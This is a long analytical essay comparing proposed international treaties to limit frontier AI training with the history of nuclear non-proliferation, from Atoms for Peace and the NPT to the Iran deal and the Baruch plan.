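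The treaty has no end date. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest what might justify lifting the restrictions: a strong, years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), broad agreement that the methods would work for superintelligence, controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They leave the details open. Both founders would have to agree to relax the rules.

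Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would lose beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the systems for tracking chips and researchers. Because the chips would still exist, a country that openly broke the rules might advance quickly, whereas rebuilding the industry from nothing might take a decade or more. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere would have to choose between living with that risk and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they see no political will for it. They therefore sketch stages that start with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then add advance notice of large training runs, and end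 with verified limits.

### The same numbers with a wider vote

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Its drafters say they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. Most of its wording matches the MIRI treaty text, and it uses the same numbers (10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and 16 H100s).

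The drafts differ mainly in who decides. The annotated treaty sets up an International Superintelligence Agency that gives every member a vote on policy. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the Security Council. It decides most matters by majority, including challenge inspections, so no government could block an inspection of itself. But the United States and China could both be outvoted on the future of their largest technology companies, and a majority of the council could change the FLOP thresholds. The two-member Council proposed by Scher and colleagues is probably easier for the leading countries to accept, though harder for everyone else.

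Under the annotated treaty, a developer may start a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if the agency does not answer within 30 days, although the agency can extend its review. Scher and colleagues require written approval from both inspectors, so a run cannot start without a reply. The annotated treaty is more lenient on training but much stricter on research. It restricts any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of frontier AI methods, along with research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues restrict only work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and they explicitly encourage research on particular applications. Their wording protects more useful science, but officials must judge which improvements count.

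### Chips for states that regulate

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge (2024), proposes an International AI Agency with a double mandate copied from the IAEA's Statute. Belfield does not want a halt, so the agency would promote frontier AI and share its benefits as well as set safety standards and check that countries apply them. Extra scrutiny would begin at about 10^26 FLOP, a threshold Belfield expects to rise over time. A developer above it would have to notify its government, and might later need a risk assessment or approval before training.

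Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny is a hundred times higher than the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. OpenAI's GPT-4, which by Belfield's figures took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, would fall below Belfield's threshold but exceed Scher and colleagues' cap twentyfold.

The "NPT for AI" is a Secure Chips Agreement. Following the export rule in Article III of the NPT, chip-producing countries would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state until the agency found its regulation adequate. The restriction would affect fewer than one in 400,000 chips made. Belfield argues that chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within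 a few years, so a buyer cannot stockpile them for long, whereas enriched uranium keeps its value.

Critics say that an IAEA for AI lacks the agreement on danger that nuclear diplomacy had. Belfield argues that tests of each new generation of models would supply the evidence. This is Belfield's sharpest disagreement with Scher and colleagues, who think developers must stop before they train a dangerous model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and a test on a finished model may come too late. Belfield answers the objection that software is intangible by arguing that training is physical and needs vast amounts of hardware and power. That is a good answer for training, but it does not cover a finished model that someone copies.

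Belfield admits that the chip agreement would reward smuggling and create a hierarchy of states like the NPT's, and that it might antagonise China. The agency would probably consist of American allies, without China as a member, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and fear of espionage. Belfield replies that export controls already shut China out, and that the agreement would at least offer a way back in. Still, a group without China could not limit the race between the United States and China. Belfield also says that the case weakens if progress stops depending on ever larger amounts of compute.

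*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, also makes access to chips depend on domestic regulation. The agreement would leave a model to national law if tests showed that it could not contribute to a large-scale catastrophe. For other models, each member state would write common standards into its own law, and a member that persistently broke them could lose access to chips and models. O'Keefe concedes that the comparison between AI chips and highly enriched uranium is imperfect, mainly because chips have far more harmless uses. A ban on exporting chips therefore takes more away from a country than a ban on exporting bomb-grade uranium.

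### Prohibition and delay

Other authors have set out aims without writing treaty articles. In Chapter 8 of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all intellectual tasks. He separates developments that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from existing powerful general AI, which institutions must manage. Prohibitions need clear definitions and international agreement, since a developer can move abroad to escape a national ban. Managing existing AI involves many grey areas, and individual countries can do much of it.

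Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Unlike uranium, chips can have controls built in by the manufacturer. A chip could be designed to work only in an approved location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a set amount of computing unless a regulator renewed its licence. But these controls act on the hardware, so they restrict a copied model only when it runs on a controlled chip.

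In a June 2026 article in Persuasion, Miotti called for the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an international ban under a "trust but verify" system. Members would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. The article includes no compute threshold and no benefits for countries that join, apart from protection against the danger of superintelligence. Miotti (2026) repeated the call in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* and urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

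Miotti responds to doubts about diplomacy by noting that people also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. That record concerns the use of nuclear weapons more than their spread. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built them despite the NPT. The treaty may still count as a success, because a few extra nuclear powers did not end the world. A ban on superintelligence has to meet a harder standard if its supporters are right about the danger, since one failure could be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues give this as their reason for writing a stronger first article than the NPT's.

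The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026. The plan has six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" as part of a deal among all the major powers, and companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence slowly. This is closer to Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier than to a ban. Kokotajlo also wants companies to be open about everything except their models' trained parameters, so that outsiders can check their work. Scher and colleagues would ban publishing some of the same information, because better training methods reduce the compute a secret project needs. Anyone combining the two proposals would have to choose between letting outsiders see the methods and keeping them from spreading.

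| Proposal | What it restricts | Where the line falls | What states outside the race get | Nuclear rule borrowed | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, and research on stronger general AI or better AI chips | Approval from 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24, or 10^23 for further training | Existing models, supervised chips, protection from superintelligence | The NPT's opening pledge; declared sites and inspections from START I, the 1991 US-Soviet missile treaty | Agreement of the founders, perhaps after decades of safety work |
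| If Anyone Builds It | The same training, and a wider range of research | The same numbers | The same, with a vote and voluntary funding | Much the same, plus a support network modelled on the IAEA's | A council majority can move the thresholds; amending the treaty needs every member's consent |
| Belfield | Unsupervised frontier training, and exports of the best AI chips | About 10^26 FLOP, rising | Chips, skills and computing infrastructure | The IAEA's double mandate and NPT Article III | For each state, adequate regulation |
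| O'Keefe | Dangerous frontier models, and non-members' access to chips | Tests of dangerous capabilities | A choice of aid, including subsidised AI and cash | Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the NPT | For each state, joining and complying |
| Aguirre | AGI and superintelligence | Between prohibited and managed AI | Continued use of managed AI | Control of a scarce material | Open-ended |
| Miotti, in Persuasion | Superintelligence | No compute figure | Protection from superintelligence | Verification backed by sanctions | Open-ended; Miotti sees no technical solution |
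| AI Futures Project, in Axios | The speed of development | An agreed slow pace | More time, and power spread over more countries | None by name; closest to limits between rivals | Superintelligence itself, in about 2040 |

### The AI counterpart of Article IV

The MIRI draft includes a version of the right of peaceful use in Article IV of the NPT, but it leaves out most of the duty to help other states. Members may own and use AI chips under supervision, while non-members can expect to be refused if they try to buy them. Scher and colleagues count this permission as an incentive to join, and the early stages of their plan mention pooled resources for countries that give up their own programmes. But the draft doesn't oblige anyone to share a model or pay for anything. The annotated treaty goes slightly further by allowing voluntary contributions that could support "beneficial uses of safe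 AI".

O'Keefe would require the states that gain most from frontier AI to share the benefits. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for their own experts, and cash. Belfield assigns this task to the international agency and points to two French proposals from the time, a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in poorer countries.

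The type of AI technology a country receives matters as much as the amount. O'Keefe warns that a state might take chips or a model's trained parameters, leave the agreement and keep them. Access over the internet carries less of this risk, because the provider can cut it off. Nuclear exporters face a similar choice between selling reactor fuel and selling centrifuges. Scher and colleagues would normally let members sell each other AI chips, but would require the Council's consent for sales of the machines that make chips, since a country could use those machines for years after it left. The safer forms of sharing also leave the recipient dependent on the supplier, which is Iran's complaint about nuclear fuel.

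The strictest drafts also leave the fewest new benefits to share. If nobody may train a general model above 10^24 FLOP, countries without advanced AI can hope for existing models and specialised tools, but not for the more advanced general models that would have followed. In return, the United States and China would accept the same cap as everyone else, which the nuclear powers have never done under the NPT. But companies that had trained large models before the treaty took effect could keep them, while nobody else could lawfully train an equivalent. The start date would then work rather like the NPT's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states, although the effect would be weaker because anyone can download open-weight models.

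O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's sharing programmes have fallen short of their promises, and that China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions. To address this, O'Keefe proposes that the likely recipients say which benefits they want and help write the agreement from the start. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, by contrast, members outside the Council may recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them.

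## What followed when nuclear technology was shared for peaceful use

President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, the programme that gave "Chips for Peace" its name, in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, 2025) describes him as worried both that someone would use nuclear weapons and that more countries would build them. He did not want rival powers to watch one another indefinitely "across a trembling world". He proposed that countries with stocks of uranium and fissile material hand some of it to an international agency, which would share it out for medicine, farming and electricity.

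The IAEA opened four years later, but it never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had in mind. Governments mostly dealt with each other directly, signing more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found very little support for the idea that suppliers signed these agreements to uphold norms against the bomb. They tended to help allies, the enemies of their enemies, and democracies. So even at the start, peaceful sharing was partly a tool of ordinary foreign policy.

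The civilian benefit is considerable, though smaller than people expected in the 1950s. Nuclear reactors supply about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, down from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s, because their output has grown little while demand has risen a great deal. Doctors also perform some 40 million procedures a year with radioactive isotopes, many of which come from reactors. Trade did much to spread the technology. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) counts 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes and notes that a few American, Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean firms design and build most reactors.

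Most parties to the NPT have never had a power reactor. What they have received under the treaty is research reactors, training and isotopes. Miller finds that more than twenty countries signed cooperation agreements on nuclear power between 1945 and 2003 but did not begin building a power reactor in that period. A right to peaceful use is worth much more to a country that can afford the equipment, and the same would probably be true of a right to use AI.

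### India and Iraq

India used peaceful nuclear assistance to make its first bomb. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors had the right to check. Indian engineers then built a reprocessing plant, using methods that the United States had made public, and separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with that plutonium. It called the explosion peaceful and maintained that it had kept its promise.

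After India's nuclear test, the suppliers could do little about its plutonium, so they founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group and changed the rules for later customers. In 1978 the United States began to require buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those that American firms had not supplied. The rest of the group adopted this condition only in 1992. In 2008 the group exempted India from it, mainly because Washington wanted closer relations. India could then import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons.

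Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared, but it ran a weapons programme at the same time, partly at the same site near Baghdad. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely without other governments noticing. American intelligence was watching for reactor purchases rather than enrichment. Miller cites a 1983 CIA report that found no identifiable weapons programme and judged that a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign supplier selling Iraq a large reactor fairly soon. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and inspectors discovered the programme.

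The accounts for declared material had been more or less in order, and that was the trouble with relying on them. The IAEA's answer was the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state can sign on top of its safeguards agreement. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997, and it changes what inspectors can look for:

- The state declares much more than nuclear material. Its declaration covers uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment.
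- Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice or less if they are already on the site.
- They can wipe surfaces for dust, which may contain particles of enriched uranium that show what a plant has been making.

About 140 states have brought the Additional Protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and some of the states that others worry about have stayed out. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021 without ratifying it. Under AI treaty drafts that rely on counting declared chips, a state could do what Iraq did and hide undeclared activity from the first day. This is presumably why Scher and colleagues add whistleblowers, intelligence services and challenge inspections.

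### North Korea and South Africa

North Korea began building a reactor suited to making plutonium in 1980. American intelligence spotted the construction in 1982 but took two more years to recognise the reactor's size and purpose. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and kept its reactors secret from the IAEA until 1992, when the agency concluded that the country had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea had said for years that it wanted nuclear energy, but satellite pictures from the early 2000s showed no power lines running to the reactors.

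Other countries then offered North Korea civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up its weapons programme. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and a consortium led by the United States was to build it power reactors that were less suited to weapons work. Construction started in 2002 and stopped the next year, after the agreement had collapsed amid American accusations that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. The freeze had held for about eight years, a respectable result given that North Korea had already cheated.

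North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the required three months ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was lifting the suspension and would be out of the treaty the following day. The other parties never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. The government dismantled its six bombs around 1990, joined the NPT in 1991, and disclosed the bombs only in 1993. Inspectors went through the records of its enrichment plant to check that no material was missing. The treaty had little to do with the decision to disarm, which came as apartheid was ending and the country's rulers wanted to end its isolation. Some also did not want to leave a bomb to their successors.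 But the treaty did give South Africa a recognised way to prove that it had disarmed. South Africa later used highly enriched uranium from the programme to make medical isotopes, so at least once, material made for weapons has been put to civilian use.

### Iran from the 2015 deal to late 2026

Dissidents exposed Iran's secret enrichment work in 2002. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts that the IAEA inspected, found Iran in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, whose sanctions led to negotiations. Those negotiations produced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, which came into force in 2016.

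This deal is a closer precedent for a compute cap than the NPT because it set numerical limits. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kg of it and run about 5,000 centrifuges at its main plant. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Iran also accepted wider inspections, and the other parties lifted sanctions in return. Iran could still run power reactors because it could import fuel.

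The IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal anyway in 2018, arguing that it gave Iran too much and that its inspections were too weak, and reimposed sanctions. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits step by step, reaching 60 per cent enrichment in 2021. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the inspectors.

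Force has not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme either. In the summer of 2026 Daalder wrote in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that the United States was at war to keep Iran from building a bomb. Late in the year Perry World House judged that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the programme or make Tehran negotiate it away had not succeeded so far. Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* rates Iran as the country most likely to leave the NPT or build weapons in violation of it.

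Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, cites the war to show how seriously governments take nuclear weapons compared with AI. It can equally be evidence of how much the rules depend on someone's willingness to fight for them. Attackers have not always waited for proof of a breach. Many of the nuclear programmes covered in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards when other states targeted them.

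Wasil draws a more hopeful lesson from the deal's short life. States' compliance with an agreement rarely stays constant forever, so an AI agreement should aim to buy time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, for research on controlling advanced AI. On that view, a deal that eventually fails has still been useful. But the Iran deal's limits held for only a little over three years, well short of 10.

### Whether peaceful help spreads the bomb

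Individual cases can support almost any view of peaceful sharing. India used shared technology to build a bomb, while Japan, Canada and Finland got electricity from it and never tried to build one. Several political scientists have therefore looked for patterns across all countries.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) combined case histories with statistical tests on the data set of more than 2,000 cooperation agreements. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Fuhrmann reasoned that civilian help trains people and supplies equipment, which makes a bomb cheaper to build and a frightened government more inclined to build one. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists, had this effect, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does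 not exist.

An agreement is a rough measure of help, since some agreements led to large projects and others to very little. Governments that already wanted a bomb may also have sought agreements, which would produce the same correlation even if the help tempted no one to seek a bomb. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Matthew Kroenig's own research emphasizes a narrower class of help, namely transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

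Miller instead asked whether countries that build power reactors go on to seek weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a power reactor in operation or under construction and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 countries that did pursue one from 1954 on, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan had begun an energy programme first. Of those five, only Argentina had a reactor running at the time, and historians dispute whether it wanted a bomb at all.

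Miller then treated each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as one observation, which gives 6,198 of them.

| Comparison | With power reactors | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme, counting operating reactors only | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction as well | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Countries that sought a bomb and got one | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

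The second row appears to support the worry, but the percentages imply that only 15 weapons programmes began in the whole period. One began in a country with an operating power reactor, and three in countries still building theirs. A difference as large as the one in the second row would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. To allow for this, Miller ran nine logistic regressions (a method that estimates how far each factor shifts the odds of an event). Seven of the nine associated energy programmes with lower odds of seeking weapons, but none of the nine results was distinguishable from zero at the usual 95 per cent level. In one of the two positive results, which used the broad measure and controlled for wealth and industry, the odds were 40 per cent higher for countries with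 energy programmes. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Dropping Iran alone weakened the strongest result linking energy programmes to seeking weapons.

The same fragility limits what Miller can claim. Fifteen events are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited power. The third row of the table is even less reliable because it depends on counting North Korea as having no energy programme. Moving North Korea to the other group changes the success rates to 50 per cent with reactors and about 29 per cent without.

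Miller also deliberately leaves out research reactors because the current policy debate is about power stations. But the plutonium in India's first device came from a research reactor. Selling power stations may add little risk while the wider trade in training, research reactors and know-how adds more, so Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right.

Miller's explanation for the weak link between civilian programmes and weapons matters more for AI than the percentages. Civilian programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but they also attract attention and make countries dependent on foreign suppliers. Visits by foreign firms and inspectors make a secret weapons project easier to notice. Sanctions also hurt more, because most power reactors need imported fuel. At the time of Miller's study, only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of them belonged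 to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. As early as 1957, a National Security Council report argued that the American lead in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards.

The United States used this position in the 1970s, when Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan tried to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology, each citing nuclear energy as the reason. In every case, Washington at least partly stopped the sales or tightened their conditions. Sharing was therefore safest when the supplier still had something to withhold, which fits O'Keefe's warning about handing over a model's trained parameters.

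The NPT's own effect is difficult to measure because governments with no interest in a bomb find it easy to sign. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, addressed this by estimating how inclined each government was to join treaties in general, based on its record with other agreements. After accounting for that inclination, the study found that members were still less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons. A general willingness to join treaties is an imperfect measure of a government's private views on the bomb, so the method reduces the problem without removing it. Still, the study is the best statistical evidence that the treaty itself had an effect.

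Fuhrmann's two results complicate any attempt to copy the NPT's bargain. Peaceful nuclear help seems to raise the risk of weapons programmes and treaty membership seems to lower it, yet the NPT offers the help as a reward for membership. Neither study estimates the net effect. It could well be favourable, since countries would probably have provided the help without the treaty, as they did in the 1950s.

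### Kennedy's 25 and today's nine

Defenders of the nuclear rules usually start from President Kennedy's remark in March 1963 that the world might have 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Today there are nine. Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, makes this comparison in Project Syndicate's *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?* and concludes that non-proliferation works when governments make it a priority. The Arms Control Association calls the non-proliferation effort since 1970 remarkably successful, and the German institute SWP (2026) points out how different international politics would be with 20 or 30 nuclear-armed states.

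The comparison between Kennedy's 25 nuclear states and today's nine is weaker than it sounds. Kennedy was describing a danger and arguing for a nuclear test ban that would help avert it, so his number was not a neutral forecast. Four countries had the bomb when he spoke, and the total has since more than doubled. The comparison also doesn't show why the total stayed below 25. By the list that Miller uses, only 17 countries pursued a weapon after 1954, and seven of them got one. Most countries with the means never made a serious attempt, and the rules explain only part of that.

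An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 argues that people who want to govern AI on the nuclear model flatter the original. (Minval carries a Russian translation, and Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* summarises it in Romanian.) According to the essay, superpower pressure and cost often did more than international institutions to restrain nuclear ambitions:

- South Korea and Taiwan stopped because the United States pressed them hard. It offered protection and access to its markets, and threatened to withdraw military support.
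- Libya gave up under long American and British pressure, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria.
- Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb cost too much.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies and turned towards regional cooperation. South Africa disarmed as its own politics changed.
- India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure, and the rules could not stop them.

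The essay also attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear force there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the American fighters sent to escort it carried nuclear weapons. These episodes are a challenge to the claim that 81 years without nuclear war prove nuclear governance works.

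The list of countries is broadly right, but the entry for Iraq is misleading. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq carried on in secret with enrichment and came closer to a bomb than before. Defeat in war and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

The essay also separates the treaty's rules too sharply from outside pressure. When Washington pressed South Korea, it could demand specifically that Seoul ratify the NPT, which it did in 1975. The sanctions on Iran rested on an IAEA finding. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus sent the nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia and joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons, in Ukraine's case after hard bargaining over money and security assurances. American and Russian pressure was again the main cause, but the treaty had already defined the status the three were pressed to accept.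 Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all pursued weapons while they were parties to the treaty, and only North Korea has obtained them. That record suggests that the rules made cheating slower and riskier, provided that a strong state was willing to act on what inspectors or spies found.

So premise 2, that nuclear rules deliver the benefits and limit the danger, holds in a weaker form than its supporters usually claim. The benefits are real, weapons have spread slowly, and the rules helped, but they did so as part of an order in which two superpowers protected and disciplined their allies and clients. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary describes non-proliferation as voluntary restraint by countries that feel safe largely because of American power. The Quincy Institute argues for renewed cooperation between the superpowers, whose arms race is weakening the tools that used to restrain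 other states.

That order is under strain. Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press argue that American promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons are losing credibility and that vulnerable countries may soon rush to build nuclear weapons of their own, according to the Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026). The United States has also lost much of its position as a seller of reactors, and with it some of the leverage that Miller describes.

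An AI agreement could probably reproduce part of this arrangement for countries that depend on others for chips and models. Washington could offer an ally access and protection in exchange for limits, much as it did with South Korea. AI would be harder to share selectively than reactors, which exporters sold to governments one agreement at a time. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes an observation from *Foreign Affairs* that nothing in the nuclear world compares with releasing a powerful and improvable tool to the general public. The race to superintelligence is mainly between the United States and China, and neither has a protector that could make it stop.

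## Limits between nuclear rivals, from 1946 to 2026

Washington and Moscow had no protector to restrain them during the Cold War either. They first agreed to limit their arsenals in 1972, 27 years after the first bomb. The boldest proposal came at the start, when only the United States had any bombs to give up.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. A panel of consultants under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted the committee's answer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts what followed and draws lessons for AI.

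The consultants believed that inspection alone would fail, because if any country could enrich uranium for peaceful reasons, inspectors would have to guess what it meant to do with the product. Their report of March 1946 divided nuclear work in two. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would do everything "dangerous", meaning anything with a military application. It would own the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that make fissile material, and it would research bombs itself. Countries could do the "safe" work, such as running power stations, under the authority's licences and inspections. A government with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The NPT later took the opposite course, so a state can lawfully own centrifuges today.

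The consultants also planned for the scheme's collapse. The authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if governments seized the plants on their soil, no power would come out far ahead. The MIRI treaty draft addresses the same worry by requiring a state to disable its chips before it leaves. The 1946 plan is probably easier to enforce, since it requires nothing from a government that has already decided to leave, but it would have left several countries close to being able to build a bomb.

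The "safe" half of the plan relied on the hope that nations could run their reactors on "denatured" fuel, which is uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope of the same element to make it unsuitable for a bomb. No ordinary chemical process could separate the isotopes.

Denaturing partly works for uranium. Mixing in uranium-238 produces something much like the low-enriched fuel that power stations use now, but a country with centrifuges can reverse the dilution fairly quickly. Denaturing failed for plutonium. The usual candidate is plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction before the bomb has compressed the metal enough. This makes a crude bomb weaker and less predictable, though still very destructive, and better designs avoid much of the problem. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium.

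The consultants did acknowledge the limits of denaturing. They wrote that denatured material did not "readily" lend itself to explosives, that a country could remove the denaturant with a large effort, and that the line between safe and dangerous work would need "constant reconsideration". Critics, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, attacked the idea soon after the report came out. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that control is easier when a technology's dangerous and productive uses separate cleanly, and that the planners relied on a speculative fix to separate them. A treaty that let everyone have "safe" AI models because of a built-in protection would run the same risk, so it would need a way to redraw the line if the protection failed.

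### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and made several changes:

- No permanent member of the Security Council could veto action on atomic matters.
- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. The original, as Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it, relied on transparency and cooperation.
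- The process would begin with a survey of uranium and other resources in the Soviet Union, before the United States gave up anything comparable.
- Private companies would do the mining and refining.

The survey was probably the worst of these for Moscow. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the survey to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Washington could then have stopped, having learned a great deal and lost little, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

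The public quarrel was mostly about the other veto, in the Security Council, which hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to threaten war, and no Security Council vote could stop them from doing so. Wallace and others said this at the time, but Baruch had told Americans that the veto issue was essential, which left little room for compromise.

Days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council, whose permanent members would keep their vetoes, would oversee the agreement. The United States could not accept a plan that required it to disarm first and trust Moscow to follow, and historians believe the Soviet government never expected it to. In December 1946 ten members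 of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

Better wording would probably not have changed Stalin's mind. After Hiroshima he was fully committed to building a bomb, he did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project.

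Washington was not very serious either. By the middle of 1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials thought that the American monopoly would last for years, although two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that others could catch up within four. Groves wrote in 1948 that Soviet industry could not come close to repeating the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, almost five years after Bush and Conant's warning.

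ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) attributes the failure to national pride. It calls giving up sovereignty over a technology "largely symbolic" and concludes that negotiators should look for ways to make it less embarrassing. That doesn't fit the Soviet case, because a country without a bomb had good military reasons to hide where its uranium was and how much it had. China might also want to hide a full list of its AI chips, and an American company might want to hide its training code.

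### Lessons from a single case

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They identify two obstacles that better diplomats could not have removed. Any plan had to proceed in stages, and each stage would help one side more than the other, so the two governments also had to agree on how large those advantages were. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet secrets to an enemy that already had the bomb. Political scientists call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

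The plan's early progress is a hopeful precedent. Within a year of Hiroshima, a proposal for a UN body to own every uranium mine became the basis of official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of the bomb, a world war that had discredited ordinary politics, a wave of new international institutions, and scientists whose prestige was at its peak. AI has not caused a comparable shock. Its accident risks are harder to see, and the people best placed to explain them often work for companies that sell it.

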